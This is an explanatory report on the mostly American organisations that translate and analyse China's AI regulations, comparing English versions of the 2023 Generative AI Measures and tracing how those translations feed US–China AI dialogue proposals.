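# Yale's Paul Tsai China Center among the English-language interpreters of Chinese AI rules

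## The organisations, their work and the people who connect them

The Paul Tsai China Center, part of Yale Law School, researches China and holds dialogues with Chinese counterparts. One of its senior fellows, Karman Lucero, studies how China governs artificial intelligence (AI). Another, Jeremy Daum, founded China Law Translate, a free website of Chinese laws in English. English readers get much of what they know about China's AI rules from a small group of mostly American organisations, including the center and the website.

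China's AI rules are public. Anyone who reads Chinese can find much of the country's technology policy, though people in Washington often call it a secret, Graham Webster said in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. Webster edits DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on behalf of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng explained that binding regulations cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar media) and generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of them, she said. The rules for public generative AI services, or Generative AI Measures, were published in draft in April 2023 and took effect on 15 August 2023. Outsiders lack the language and a sense of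 how a given rule fits into the rest of Chinese law.

### The center at Yale

Paul Gewirtz, a professor of constitutional law, founded the center in 1999 as the China Law Center, according to his biography at the 21st Century China Center in San Diego. Under President Clinton, he had led a programme of legal cooperation that Clinton and Jiang Zemin launched at their summit in October 1997, the Yale Daily News reported. The center's early work was similar, with joint projects with Chinese experts on administrative law, criminal law and the courts.

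For its first 17 years the center relied on alumni gifts, grants and support from the Law School. ChinaCSR reported that one five-year grant from the Hewlett Foundation was among the largest any foundation had made to a Yale Law School programme. In March 2016 Joseph Tsai, a Yale graduate and executive at the Chinese internet company Alibaba, gave $30 million, and Yale renamed the center after his father, as Welitzkin reported in *Yale receives $30m gift for China Center* (2016). Alibaba now has AI teams, so the donor's company works under the rules that the center's fellows interpret, but Gewirtz's description of the center's work at the time of the gift covered only legal reform and US–China relations, not AI.

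Lucero is the fellow who works most directly on the subject. Before Yale he studied AI's effects on law at the Data & Society Research Institute and handled AI and telecoms policy in Microsoft's US government affairs office, according to Lawfare's *Karman Lucero*. In May 2026 Yale Center Beijing listed him and Han Wu, a partner at the law firm King & Wood, for the first event in a series comparing American and Chinese AI law. They were to discuss real disputes over AI inputs (copyrighted work, personal data) and outputs (deepfakes, misinformation), and how the other country's law might have handled each. Lucero has also organised several ongoing "track 1.5 and track 2" dialogues on AI governance between the two countries.

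Those terms come from diplomacy. Track 1 meetings are formal ones between diplomats and other government insiders. Track II meetings are led by non-governmental experts and practitioners, as DefenseScoop (2024) explained in its coverage of US–China talks on AI in Thailand, and former officials often take part. Track 1.5 meetings include both serving officials and outsiders. The unofficial formats appeal because participants can try out an idea before their governments have settled on a position, which is how Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the think tank's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University.

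Daum's main field is criminal procedure, especially the treatment of juveniles and the mentally ill, and he is an authority on China's "social credit system", according to ChinaFile's *Jeremy Daum*. He also co-wrote a book on American death-penalty law for Chinese readers. He lived in Beijing for many years and has since moved back to the United States, The Wire China reported. A generalist's legal training can help in translating AI rules. The first article of the Generative AI Measures bases them on the Cybersecurity Law and other existing statutes, so a translator has to know how earlier laws use the same terms.

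### How China Law Translate works

The fullest account of the site is *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?*, an interview Daum gave to China Law & Policy in April 2015. He said he started the site out of "pure selfishness", because he constantly used the translations himself. In 2013 China had a newly revised Criminal Procedure Law of 290 articles. The Supreme People's Court added an interpretation of 548 articles, the national prosecutor's office one of 708, and the Ministry of Public Security implementing rules of 376, bringing the total to more than 1,900. Foreign specialists were translating parts of such texts for their own use, often the same parts, and seldom shared the results. Daum wanted a place where they could pool the work in small pieces and debate its accuracy, and so begin to standardise English terms for legal ideas peculiar to China.

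The software splits each document into single sentences. A visitor opens a translation panel, clicks on a sentence and edits it, and later visitors see the new wording. Sentences that nobody has translated stay in Chinese. The site logs every change so that an editor can undo vandalism. It also credits contributors who log in, though Daum found that most preferred to stay anonymous. When someone donated a complete translation, he expected to post a PDF of it beside the editable version, so that nobody would blame the donor for later changes. The instructions to early contributors, which The Living Library reproduced, warned readers that some texts were incomplete or "translated less than fluently".

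Few visitors edited the translations. Daum said only about 1% had ever opened the translation panel, and the share who corrected anything must have been even smaller. Although the site looked like Wikipedia, its quality depended on a handful of people, chiefly Daum. Asked how he guaranteed accuracy, he replied, "Oh, hah, I don't." He argued in defence that readers could fix mistakes they saw, and that even native speakers disagree about what legal terms mean. He thought the site was as good as the paid services, which concentrated on business law, while his volunteers translated public law and drafts that others were unlikely to translate. The draft laws on domestic violence and counter-terrorism were among the busiest pages in 2015. Daum was surprised that about a fifth of the traffic came from people in China reading Chinese law in Chinese. He guessed it was probably because his pages were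 easier to search than the alternatives.

This describes the site in 2015. It is unclear whether strangers can still edit its text, how much of the work Daum now does alone, who funds the site, and how it is formally tied to the center. Biographies describe Daum as both a senior fellow at Yale and the site's founder and contributing editor, without explaining how the roles are related, while Lawfare's *Jeremy Daum* gives only the Yale titles. The Australian National University's library record for China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists the site as both author and publisher and does not mention Yale. A cataloguer would have copied that from the web page, so it is evidence of how the site presents itself, not of who owns or funds it. Daum's Yale post presumably gives him some of the time he spends on the site,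 but the public record does not settle whether China Law Translate is a Yale project.

### What the other organisations produce

DigiChina most closely resembles Daum's site because it also publishes free translations, but it covers only technology policy and adds more commentary. It grew out of informal work by analysts at several think tanks, consultancies and universities, who then took the idea to New America, a Washington think tank. DigiChina dates its first publications to 2017 and names the Ford Foundation as its main funder, with earlier money from an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT. When Stanford interviewed Webster, before the 2020 presidential election, more than 40 people had contributed and the project had published over 80 translations and analyses. The Ford grant was then to "keep the lights on for two years". Output has since fallen, with six newsletters sent to subscribers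 in 2023 and two in 2024. DigiChina was still publishing in December 2025, when it released an assessment of China's open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run.

DigiChina's most distinctive product is the expert forum, in which several specialists each write a short analysis of the same new document. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released a scholars' draft of a general AI law. Its central proposal was a "negative list" of AI products for which developers would need a permit, while other products would need only a filing. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the draft, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI saw signs that Chinese and international experts were converging in the articles on large general-purpose models and human control. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology, and doubted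 that a new national AI office would end the turf wars between regulators unless it got concrete powers. Qiheng Chen objected that the draft did not treat open-source models separately.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, concentrates on how the rules are made. Matt Sheehan, who lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, began a three-part series on the subject with *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, and discussed it in The Wire China's *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023). He is now a senior fellow, according to Carnegie's page *Matt Sheehan*, and runs its China AI initiative with Scott Singer. According to Carnegie's page, one of the initiative's aims is to build up the wider community of analysts who study Chinese AI, so Carnegie's network is partly deliberate.

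Concordia AI is Chinese, so "Western analysts" is the wrong name for the whole group. It is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Its main English publication is a recurring survey. The 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, ran to 107 slides and counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models. Eleven research groups produced a large share of them. A new edition came out in July 2026. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had reached its 31st brief by late October. Concordia also tests models. It launched the second version of its risk monitoring platform at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where it also held a safety forum whose guests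 included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Concordia's staff therefore know the Chinese debate more closely than anyone at Yale or Stanford can. They also depend on good relations with some of the bodies they write about, and their subject is narrower, since they read Chinese policy for what it means for AI safety. In her talk, for example, Ng granted that the CAC's existing rules aim at social stability and data security, then pointed out that regulators could use the same tools, such as the algorithm registry and its accompanying self-assessment, against dangers like AI help with biological weapons.

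Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs the most conventional translation operation. For *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), another draft by scholars, CSET hired a commercial firm, Etcetera Language Group, to translate the text, and its translation manager, Ben Murphy, edited the result. The document opens with the source, an archived copy of the Chinese, the date, and the names of the translator and editor. Readers therefore know who is responsible for the wording, which is harder to establish for a page that anonymous volunteers can change.

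CSET also hosts AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards from the United States and elsewhere, with summaries and thematic tags. It opened in 2024 and holds more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*. Teams at Purdue, MIT and Carnegie Mellon help find and label them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *ETO AGORA* has a separate collection of Chinese law and policy. The archive's entry for the Generative AI Measures, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, reproduces China Law Translate's text, which it labels unofficial, rather than a translation commissioned by CSET.

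Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, does this work alone. Ding translates Chinese writing on AI in a roughly weekly newsletter that readers pay for through voluntary subscriptions, as Ding notes in *ChinAI #343*.

### People and shared work

The clearest personal link is between Yale and Stanford, through Webster. He was responsible for the center's Track II dialogues for five years and then led its programmes on cyberspace and high technology, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). He told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that he was still at Yale when colleagues elsewhere "roped" him into what became DigiChina. The project's editor therefore came from the center, though the project was first based at New America.

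Samm Sacks, who works on data governance and US–China technology relations, has a similar record. She was a senior fellow at the center by June 2020, when she appeared on the Technology Policy Institute's *Samm Sacks on the US-China Technology Relationship, Huawei, TikTok, and More* (2020), and the American Academy in Berlin still listed her as one in its spring 2025 class. She has also written for DigiChina, as its *Samm Sacks* page shows. By July 2026 her biography at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations placed her at Johns Hopkins and New America and no longer mentioned Yale. The biography was for a panel on export controls and open-source models that Webster moderated.

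The center's other close connection is with Brookings, the Washington think tank. The two institutions announced a partnership in early 2018, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2018). It was to include an annual symposium in Washington, joint papers and closed-door meetings with Chinese counterparts. Gewirtz told the Yale Daily News that he hoped for better access to officials and experts in the capital. Gewirtz, Jamie Horsley and Susan Thornton hold posts at both institutions, according to the Brookings staff list. When one of them publishes with Brookings, readers may well count Brookings and the center as separate sources, even though the author belongs to both.

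Some of these organisations are also linked by documents their people worked on together. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the Academy's draft law credits Concordia AI with organising the work and Ng and Zhou with editing it. The other contributors included Murphy of CSET, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who co-founded DigiChina. DigiChina published the text with a note that its editors had not checked it for accuracy. Ng of Concordia and Singer of Carnegie are both listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ng's work for Concordia has also included Track II dialogues on AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, so the center is not the only one of these organisations involved in such dialogues.

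Records like these are good evidence of contact and of who does which job. They are also a reason not to count the organisations as independent sources, since the same wording at CSET and at China Law Translate comes from a single translation. They are weak evidence of influence, because the subjects of biographies or their employers usually write them, and they list posts and projects without the results. Webster met Chinese experts and former officials during his five years in charge of the center's dialogues, but the records do not show whether anyone in either government decided anything differently as a result.

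## One regulation in several English versions and readings

The Generative AI Measures have only 24 articles, and several organisations have translated them into English. Readers of Chinese can compare the translations with the original, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), and see how far analysts' conclusions depend on the translators' choices.

### From draft to final

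Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the April 2023 draft for DigiChina and printed the Chinese underneath. Article 4 of that draft required providers to make generated content "true and accurate" (真实准确), which no developer of language models could guarantee. Article 4(5) of the final text is weaker. In China Law Translate's version, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces in AGORA, providers must "employ effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, which matches the Chinese (采取有效措施). A chatbot that made something up would have put its provider in breach of the draft, but the provider complies with the final text if it has taken effective steps to reduce such errors.

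The CAC loosened the rule on training data in the same way. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from duties of outcome to duties of conduct. They also note that the CAC dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, a ban on profiling users, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Providers can still face penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and the other statutes named in Article 21. The Library of Congress (2023) noted that the CAC also removed the requirement for users to register their real names. That deletion may matter less than it seems, because the draft clause only invoked the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

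Readers who rely on the draft will therefore think the law is harsher than it is, and some prominent commentary still describes the draft rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the "true and accurate" rule a "potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. His paper came out on 10 July 2023, the date on the final Measures, so it analyses the draft. A later note calls the final version "significantly less restrictive", but the summary at the top still describes the draft rule. Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures* links to China Law Translate's final text but still lists real-name verification among the requirements.

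The technical standard that supports the Measures softened in the same way. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, proposed in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) that output "shall not contain erroneous content". The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), only directs providers to use technical measures to reduce errors. It does set numerical thresholds that the Measures lack. Providers must reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90% of sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. Someone who wants to know how a provider tests a chatbot needs the standard as well as the Measures.

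### Clauses that differ between versions

The most consequential mistranslation is in Article 6, whose Chinese text encourages the sharing of 算力, or computing power. China Law Translate has "algorithm resources", while Digital Policy Alert's *China*, another free translation, correctly has "computing power resources". Sun and Zeng quote China Law Translate's wording and repeat the error in their analysis, writing that the new provisions emphasise infrastructure for sharing "data resources and algorithms".

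It also obscures a real policy, a national plan to link data centres so that companies could use one another's spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium, described the plan in The China Project's spring 2023 podcast *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. She thought that pooling might give China time while American export controls kept the best chips out of reach. Article 6 fits that plan, which is very different from asking companies to share their algorithms.

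China Law Translate makes a smaller mistake in Article 19, on what inspectors may ask about training data. The Chinese list includes the data's scale (规模), which the site translates as "models". In Article 4(1), the Chinese forbids generating (不得生成, "must not generate") content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism and so on. AGORA's copy of China Law Translate's text lists this content but has no verb forbidding it, though most readers will guess the sense. It is unclear whether China Law Translate left the verb out or AGORA lost it while reformatting. The "algorithm resources" mistake also appears in Sun and Zeng's quotation, so AGORA did not introduce it.

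Digital Policy Alert gets these three clauses right but leaves out two paragraphs that matter to anyone studying surveillance or privacy. One, in Article 11, requires providers to handle people's requests to see, correct or delete their personal data. The other, in Article 14, requires them to act against users who break the law, to keep records and to report to the authorities. Its Article 4(1) also opens with "Generated contents shall adhere", which is close to the draft. In the final Chinese, the duty falls on those who provide *and use* the services, and Sun and Zeng count this change from the draft among the notable ones.

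The English versions differ on what to call a company that decides how to use personal data (处理者). China Law Translate and DigiChina use "handler", while Digital Policy Alert and the Lexis China subscription translation quoted by the Library of Congress use "processor". "Processor" sounds more natural, but in European law a processor only acts on someone else's instructions. The lawyers Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan explained in DigiChina's expert forum on the draft, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, that the Chinese term is essentially equivalent to the European "data controller", the party with the main responsibility. "Handler" is clumsy, but it avoids confusion with the European "processor". Standardising English terms for Chinese law, as Daum hopes for, would be useful in cases like this.

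### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". It occurs throughout the Measures, and the two free translations make nearly opposite choices:

| Article | Chinese | China Law Translate | Digital Policy Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 发展和安全并重 | "development and security" | "development and safety" |
| 6 | 安全可信的芯片 | "safe and reliable chips" | "secure and trusted chips" |
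| 13 | 安全、稳定、持续的服务 | "safe, stable, and sustained services" | "secure, stable, and sustained services" |
| 17 | 安全评估 | "security assessments" | "security assessments" |

No single English word would suit all four. In Article 3 "security" is probably better, because pairing development with *anquan* is a set Communist Party phrase that applies to much more than AI. For a chatbot that has to keep running, either word would work.

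The translator's choice of words affects what people find when they search in English. The noun "safety" does not appear in China Law Translate's version of the Measures, but it appears once in Digital Policy Alert's. A researcher who searched for Chinese "AI safety" rules would find only the second, though both translate the same law.

The opposite mistake is possible with the 2025 standard. Its Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title, as they had in its forerunner, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). CSET's translation uses "safety" because, according to a translator's note, the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. But CSET could not use "safety" throughout. The full title begins with "Cybersecurity Technology", where "security" translates the same Chinese word,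 *anquan*, and the introduction mentions two companion standards, one as "Safety Specifications" and the other as "Security Specifications".

"Safety" in the standard's title may also mislead people who associate the word with dangerous or uncontrollable models. CSET pointed out in its introduction to the 2023 draft that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar everywhere. Other parts, such as guidelines on answering questions about the country's political system and history, are specific to China's censored internet. The final standard also has providers check their models for hidden backdoors, a concern that safety researchers anywhere would recognise. The document is therefore partly about AI safety in the usual English sense and partly about censorship.

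Some writers use both "safety" and "security", or their adjectives. Sheehan quotes Xi Jinping's instruction that AI be "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", and Zou and Zhang's journal article on the Measures refers to "information content safety and security". Using both words is ugly, but it doesn't hide the ambiguity, and readers can find the passage by searching for either one.

### How the analysts read the draft

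Daum saw little new in the draft. He told The China Project that it dealt with much the same issues as the deep synthesis rules, which had taken effect only that January. He thought the CAC was applying its existing controls on speech and data to a new technology, as it had done with livestreaming and comment sections. He sorted its concerns into censorship, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation and privacy, and thought only censorship took a form specific to China.

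Daum's objections were legal. He questioned what "accurate" training data would mean. A painting of a unicorn is false, since there are no unicorns, but a faithful photograph of the painting is accurate. The copyright clause seemed circular to him because it banned data that infringed copyright, when the open question was whether training on a work infringes it. The CAC later relaxed the accuracy requirement, but the circularity remains, since Article 7 of the final text still forbids infringing rights that others "lawfully" enjoy without settling whether training does so. Daum also warned against reading grand strategy into what he called a "band aid". China's long-term plans, for computing power or a market in data, were a different kind of document, and foreign governments and journalists tended to treat all these documents alike.

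The contributors to DigiChina's forum were more interested in how the draft would affect the industry. Helen Toner, then at CSET and on the board of OpenAI, expected the data rules to make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble large enough datasets. She also asked why Article 2 covered research when the other articles addressed only providers. The final text addresses both points by relaxing the data rules and excluding research that developers do not offer to the public. Paul Triolo observed that keyword censorship would not work on a chatbot, so regulators would have to push companies to align the models politically. Creemers predicted that industrial policy would steer Chinese services towards narrow tasks, such as those in cars and household appliances. That looks wrong in hindsight, at least for the industry as a whole, because the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include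 DeepSeek and MiniMax, which are known for general-purpose models.

Concordia AI reads the same rules with severe risks in mind. The Measures give only limited support to Ng's suggestion that regulators could use their existing tools against biological threats. Article 17 requires an assessment when a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", so the requirement depends on the service's influence on the public rather than the model's capabilities. Article 2 excludes models that a company uses only internally, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and stay outside the Measures as long as it did not release it to the public. Ng may still be right that extending a working registry is easier than creating a new one.

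### Whether the rules matter, and who makes them

Sheehan complained that foreigners seldom read the rules. He said some dismissed them as meaningless, while others used them as a political prop. As an example of the latter, he cited Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who called China's efforts a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road".

Sheehan argued that China's AI regulations are worth studying because they change what companies build, and those changes travel abroad with Chinese exports and research. He was answering a serious objection, that Xi and the Communist Party can disregard their own regulations whenever they like, and he granted that it reflects something real about China. There is some evidence that the rules affect companies. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings and received approval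 within three weeks of the Measures taking effect, though some may have filed voluntarily.

The reply works because the Measures mostly bind companies, and the party's freedom to ignore a rule does not give Baidu the same freedom. It does not show that the rules restrain the state, or that the text predicts when officials will act. Daum said that Chinese speech rules target disturbances more than content itself. Much forbidden material circulates until it causes trouble, he said, while the threat of punishment keeps the rest in check. On that account, a careful translation is a much better guide to what officials may punish than to what they will punish.

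Sheehan also wanted to correct the idea that Xi decides everything. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A real-world change, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology define that problem and rule out some answers. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue over solutions, and finally the ministries bargain over a text. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

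Sheehan's best example comes from the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he linked a clause protecting delivery workers to a viral 2020 magazine article, which drew on work by Chinese sociologists. The article caused an outcry, and within a year regulators had written protections into the rules. He also found that technology companies had nudged regulators away from "deepfakes" and towards the blander "deep synthesis".

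The Generative AI Measures seem to fit the funnel. The CAC wrote the draft alone and issued the final text with six other agencies. Sun and Zeng link several changes between the two versions to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes under the industry ministry, though they infer this from public statements rather than any record of the drafting. The 2025 standard is more direct evidence. Sheehan had named Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, as a notable voice in the debate. The standard lists a Zhang Linghan among its main drafters, and that university among its drafting organisations, alongside Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. But if the funnel's layers can act in any order and with any weight, almost any regulation will fit, so forecasting new regulations is a better test of the funnel than explaining past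 ones.

### The AI law that has not come, and the newest rules

Sheehan made such a forecast in 2023, just after the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law. He expected the law to be a capstone to the narrower regulations, as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had been to years of internet rules. He wrote that there was no firm deadline, but that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and then undergo six to eighteen months of revision. By February 2024 Sheehan was more cautious and described China as "debating whether" to have such a law. China still had no single comprehensive AI law in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026). An English reader could easily mistake the scholars' drafts that DigiChina and CSET translated for government bills.

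His prediction that China would keep issuing rules for particular uses was more accurate. *China and Asia Pacific* (Shi, 2026), a lawyer's presentation, lists later measures on labelling AI-generated content, on ethics reviews and on what Shi calls "AI Personified Interactive" services. The last set, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI that behaves like a person, such as companion chatbots. Its Chinese title uses 拟人化, literally "made to resemble a human", which other English writers translate as "human-like" or "anthropomorphic". Someone who knows only one of these terms may not find commentary that uses another. The same problem arises with *anquan*, but it is less serious here because all three English terms express the same idea.

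### What machine translation leaves to people

Daum told The China Project in 2023 that he had not used ChatGPT to translate the draft, but other people evidently did use software to translate the final text. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), as copied on the law firm Sidley's website, appears to be a browser's automatic translation from April 2024. It has "Make No. 15" instead of "Order No. 15", because the character for an order can also mean "to make" someone do something. It also splits the list of statutes in Article 1 in two, so that the Measures seem to be "formulated by" the laws they are based on. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an unofficial version on the Digital Watch website, has the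 same "Make" and gets a minister's name wrong.

Yet both versions keep the prohibition in Article 4(1), which AGORA's copy of China Law Translate's text lacks. Professionals also sometimes get names wrong. Lexis China's version has "Cao Shuming" for Cao Shumin, the head of the broadcasting regulator. Translation software has improved much since 2024, so the slips in the Sidley copy are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The copy does show that even the older software could produce a usable draft, with errors that a reader of Chinese could correct in minutes.

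Errors are harder to notice in fluent text. AGORA's summary of the Measures, which the Emerging Technology Observatory labels as machine-generated and awaiting review, states that providers must "ensure content accuracy", a rule the CAC abandoned in July 2023. A reader who consulted China Law Translate's chart comparing the draft with the final text would catch the mistake.

CSET has continued to pay human translators, including for its May 2026 translation of the 2025 standard. Besides the note on "safety", the translation has notes directing readers to the earlier draft and the 2024 forerunner so that they can trace the changes. Another note explains that 境外, which CSET translates as "foreign", literally means outside the borders of mainland China. Under the standard, providers who use foreign training data are to combine it reasonably with domestic data. Without the note, few English readers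 would realise that a dataset from Hong Kong counts as foreign.

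## Whose translations the research and policy proposals cite

Sheehan's 2023 paper on how China makes its AI rules includes a table of the main policy documents, with a link to each Chinese original and to an English version where there was one. He refers to ten documents, but the table lists nine. DigiChina translated four of them, China Law Translate three and CSET one. The ninth, a 2022 opinion on the ethics of science and technology from the party's Central Committee and the State Council, had no English translation.

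China Law Translate's share includes the two binding regulations in the table, on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and Sheehan uses its English titles for both. DigiChina's share includes the 2017 national AI development plan and the draft of the Generative AI Measures. One would expect roughly this division between a lawyer's site and a technology policy project, but nine documents chosen by one author are too few to prove a pattern.

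A link like this shows that the author had the translation at hand, but not that the conclusion would have been different without it. Sheehan reads Chinese and links the original in every row, so he may have added the English mainly to let readers check his account. He wrote that international discussion had largely ignored China's technology policy ten years earlier, but that by 2023 translations and analyses often appeared within days of a document's release. He presented his own project as building on that work. Sheehan belongs to the community he was praising, but he was also in a good position to know what it had changed.

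### Copies of the translations

Footnote counts miss people who read a translation somewhere other than the translator's own site. AGORA's copy of China Law Translate's translation of the Generative AI Measures links to the original page, but the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that the copy may omit the translator's notes. Researchers who find the Measures on AGORA may well cite it or the CAC without mentioning Daum's site.

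The Australian National University also keeps a copy. According to the university's library record, someone saved China Law Translate's page on 28 July 2023, 18 days after the date on the Measures, and the library added the PDF to its collection that August. The file's identifier, "ChinAI_601", suggests that it belongs to a large set of documents on Chinese AI. Web pages change, so scholars can use this dated copy to check the translation's wording in its first weeks. The two copies show that two institutions chose the same English translation, but they do not show how many people read it.

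### A study of what the two countries already agree on

One research project connects the translations, the archives and US–China diplomacy. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) asked which subjects would give US–China talks the best chance of progress. They compared each side's existing documents, then set aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes. The policy paper came out in January 2025, and an academic version followed later that year at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

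In April 2024 the team collected 44 government policies and company governance documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They found these through Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation around the world, and Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China. They read each document in its original language and used categories adapted from AGORA to code the risks it addressed and, separately, the governance methods it supported. They graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

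The areas of strong or moderate overlap included concerns about algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems, the importance of consulting many kinds of stakeholders, and the use of AI to improve safety. Siddiqui and colleagues used these results to recommend topics for different kinds of talks. They wanted the two governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep such capabilities from non-state actors. Governments and companies could work together on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail), perhaps through the International Organization for Standardization. Industry groups could bring in Chinese companies to work on content provenance (establishing where an image or text came from). Track II dialogues could take up newer ideas about safety, and the team suggested adding AI topics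 to an existing Yale dialogue.

The grades are less precise than they look, because the researchers did not report a formal measure of how often two people coding the same document would agree. The line between "moderate" and "weak" therefore depends on the team's judgement. The American side also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, the day the policy paper was published, so part of the common ground no longer existed when the paper appeared. The set of Chinese documents is also out of date, since China has added the standard for generative AI and the rules on companion chatbots since April 2024.

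The team avoided translators' mistakes by reading the originals, but still had to fit Chinese terms into AGORA's English categories. Anyone coding a Chinese passage about *anquan*, for example, has to choose between safety and security. Inconsistent choices for similar passages can make two countries seem to agree or disagree more than they do.

The team analysed 30 Chinese documents without needing translations. The references in the academic version credit only four translations, one by China Law Translate, one by CSET and two by Jeffrey Ding, a co-author of the study.

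There may be a fifth uncredited use. The academic version quotes the Generative AI Measures on cooperating with other countries "in an equal and mutually beneficial way" and names no translator. China Law Translate's version of Article 6 has the same seven words. The Chinese phrase is a stock one (平等互利, "equality and mutual benefit"), so the team could have arrived at the same English independently, but copying seems more likely. The lack of a credit did no harm here, but two sentences later China Law Translate's version of the article has the mistaken "algorithm resources". If the paper had quoted that phrase instead, readers would have had no way to trace the error to its source.

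Citation counts are too low because some quotations are uncredited and because the counts cover only wording. Digital Policy Alert and Concordia helped determine which Chinese documents the study included, and AGORA supplied the categories for comparing them. I expect a missing document or a badly drawn category would have affected the results more than any of the four credited translations did.

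### Proposals for talks since 2025

In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, drew on the study in an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk about how the two governments should prepare for talks on AI safety. Kimmel had asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. He took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from press coverage. Seven of the respondents were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked on Track II dialogues or AI safety.

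The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost everything. The sample was small and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so the gap between the groups is only suggestive. Kimmel's work does show a route by which Chinese documents reach policy advice. The study drew on the documents, Kimmel took topics from the study, and the experts rated them. None of these steps depended on a translation.

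Other American proposals appeared around the same time, most of them prompted by the meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026:

- Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, urged the two sides to compare how they test models for extreme risks.
- MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, wanted regular exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining.
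- Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argued for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons while sharing some of what it learns.
- The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from a left-leaning Washington think tank, called for talks about slowing the development of the most advanced models.
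- Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a permanent channel modelled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea.

Two other publications are useful for comparison. Carnegie's Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed a Chinese framework on AI risks in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

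| Publication | What it uses as evidence about China | Translator or translation site named |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Singer | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None for the framework, which they link on the CAC's site |
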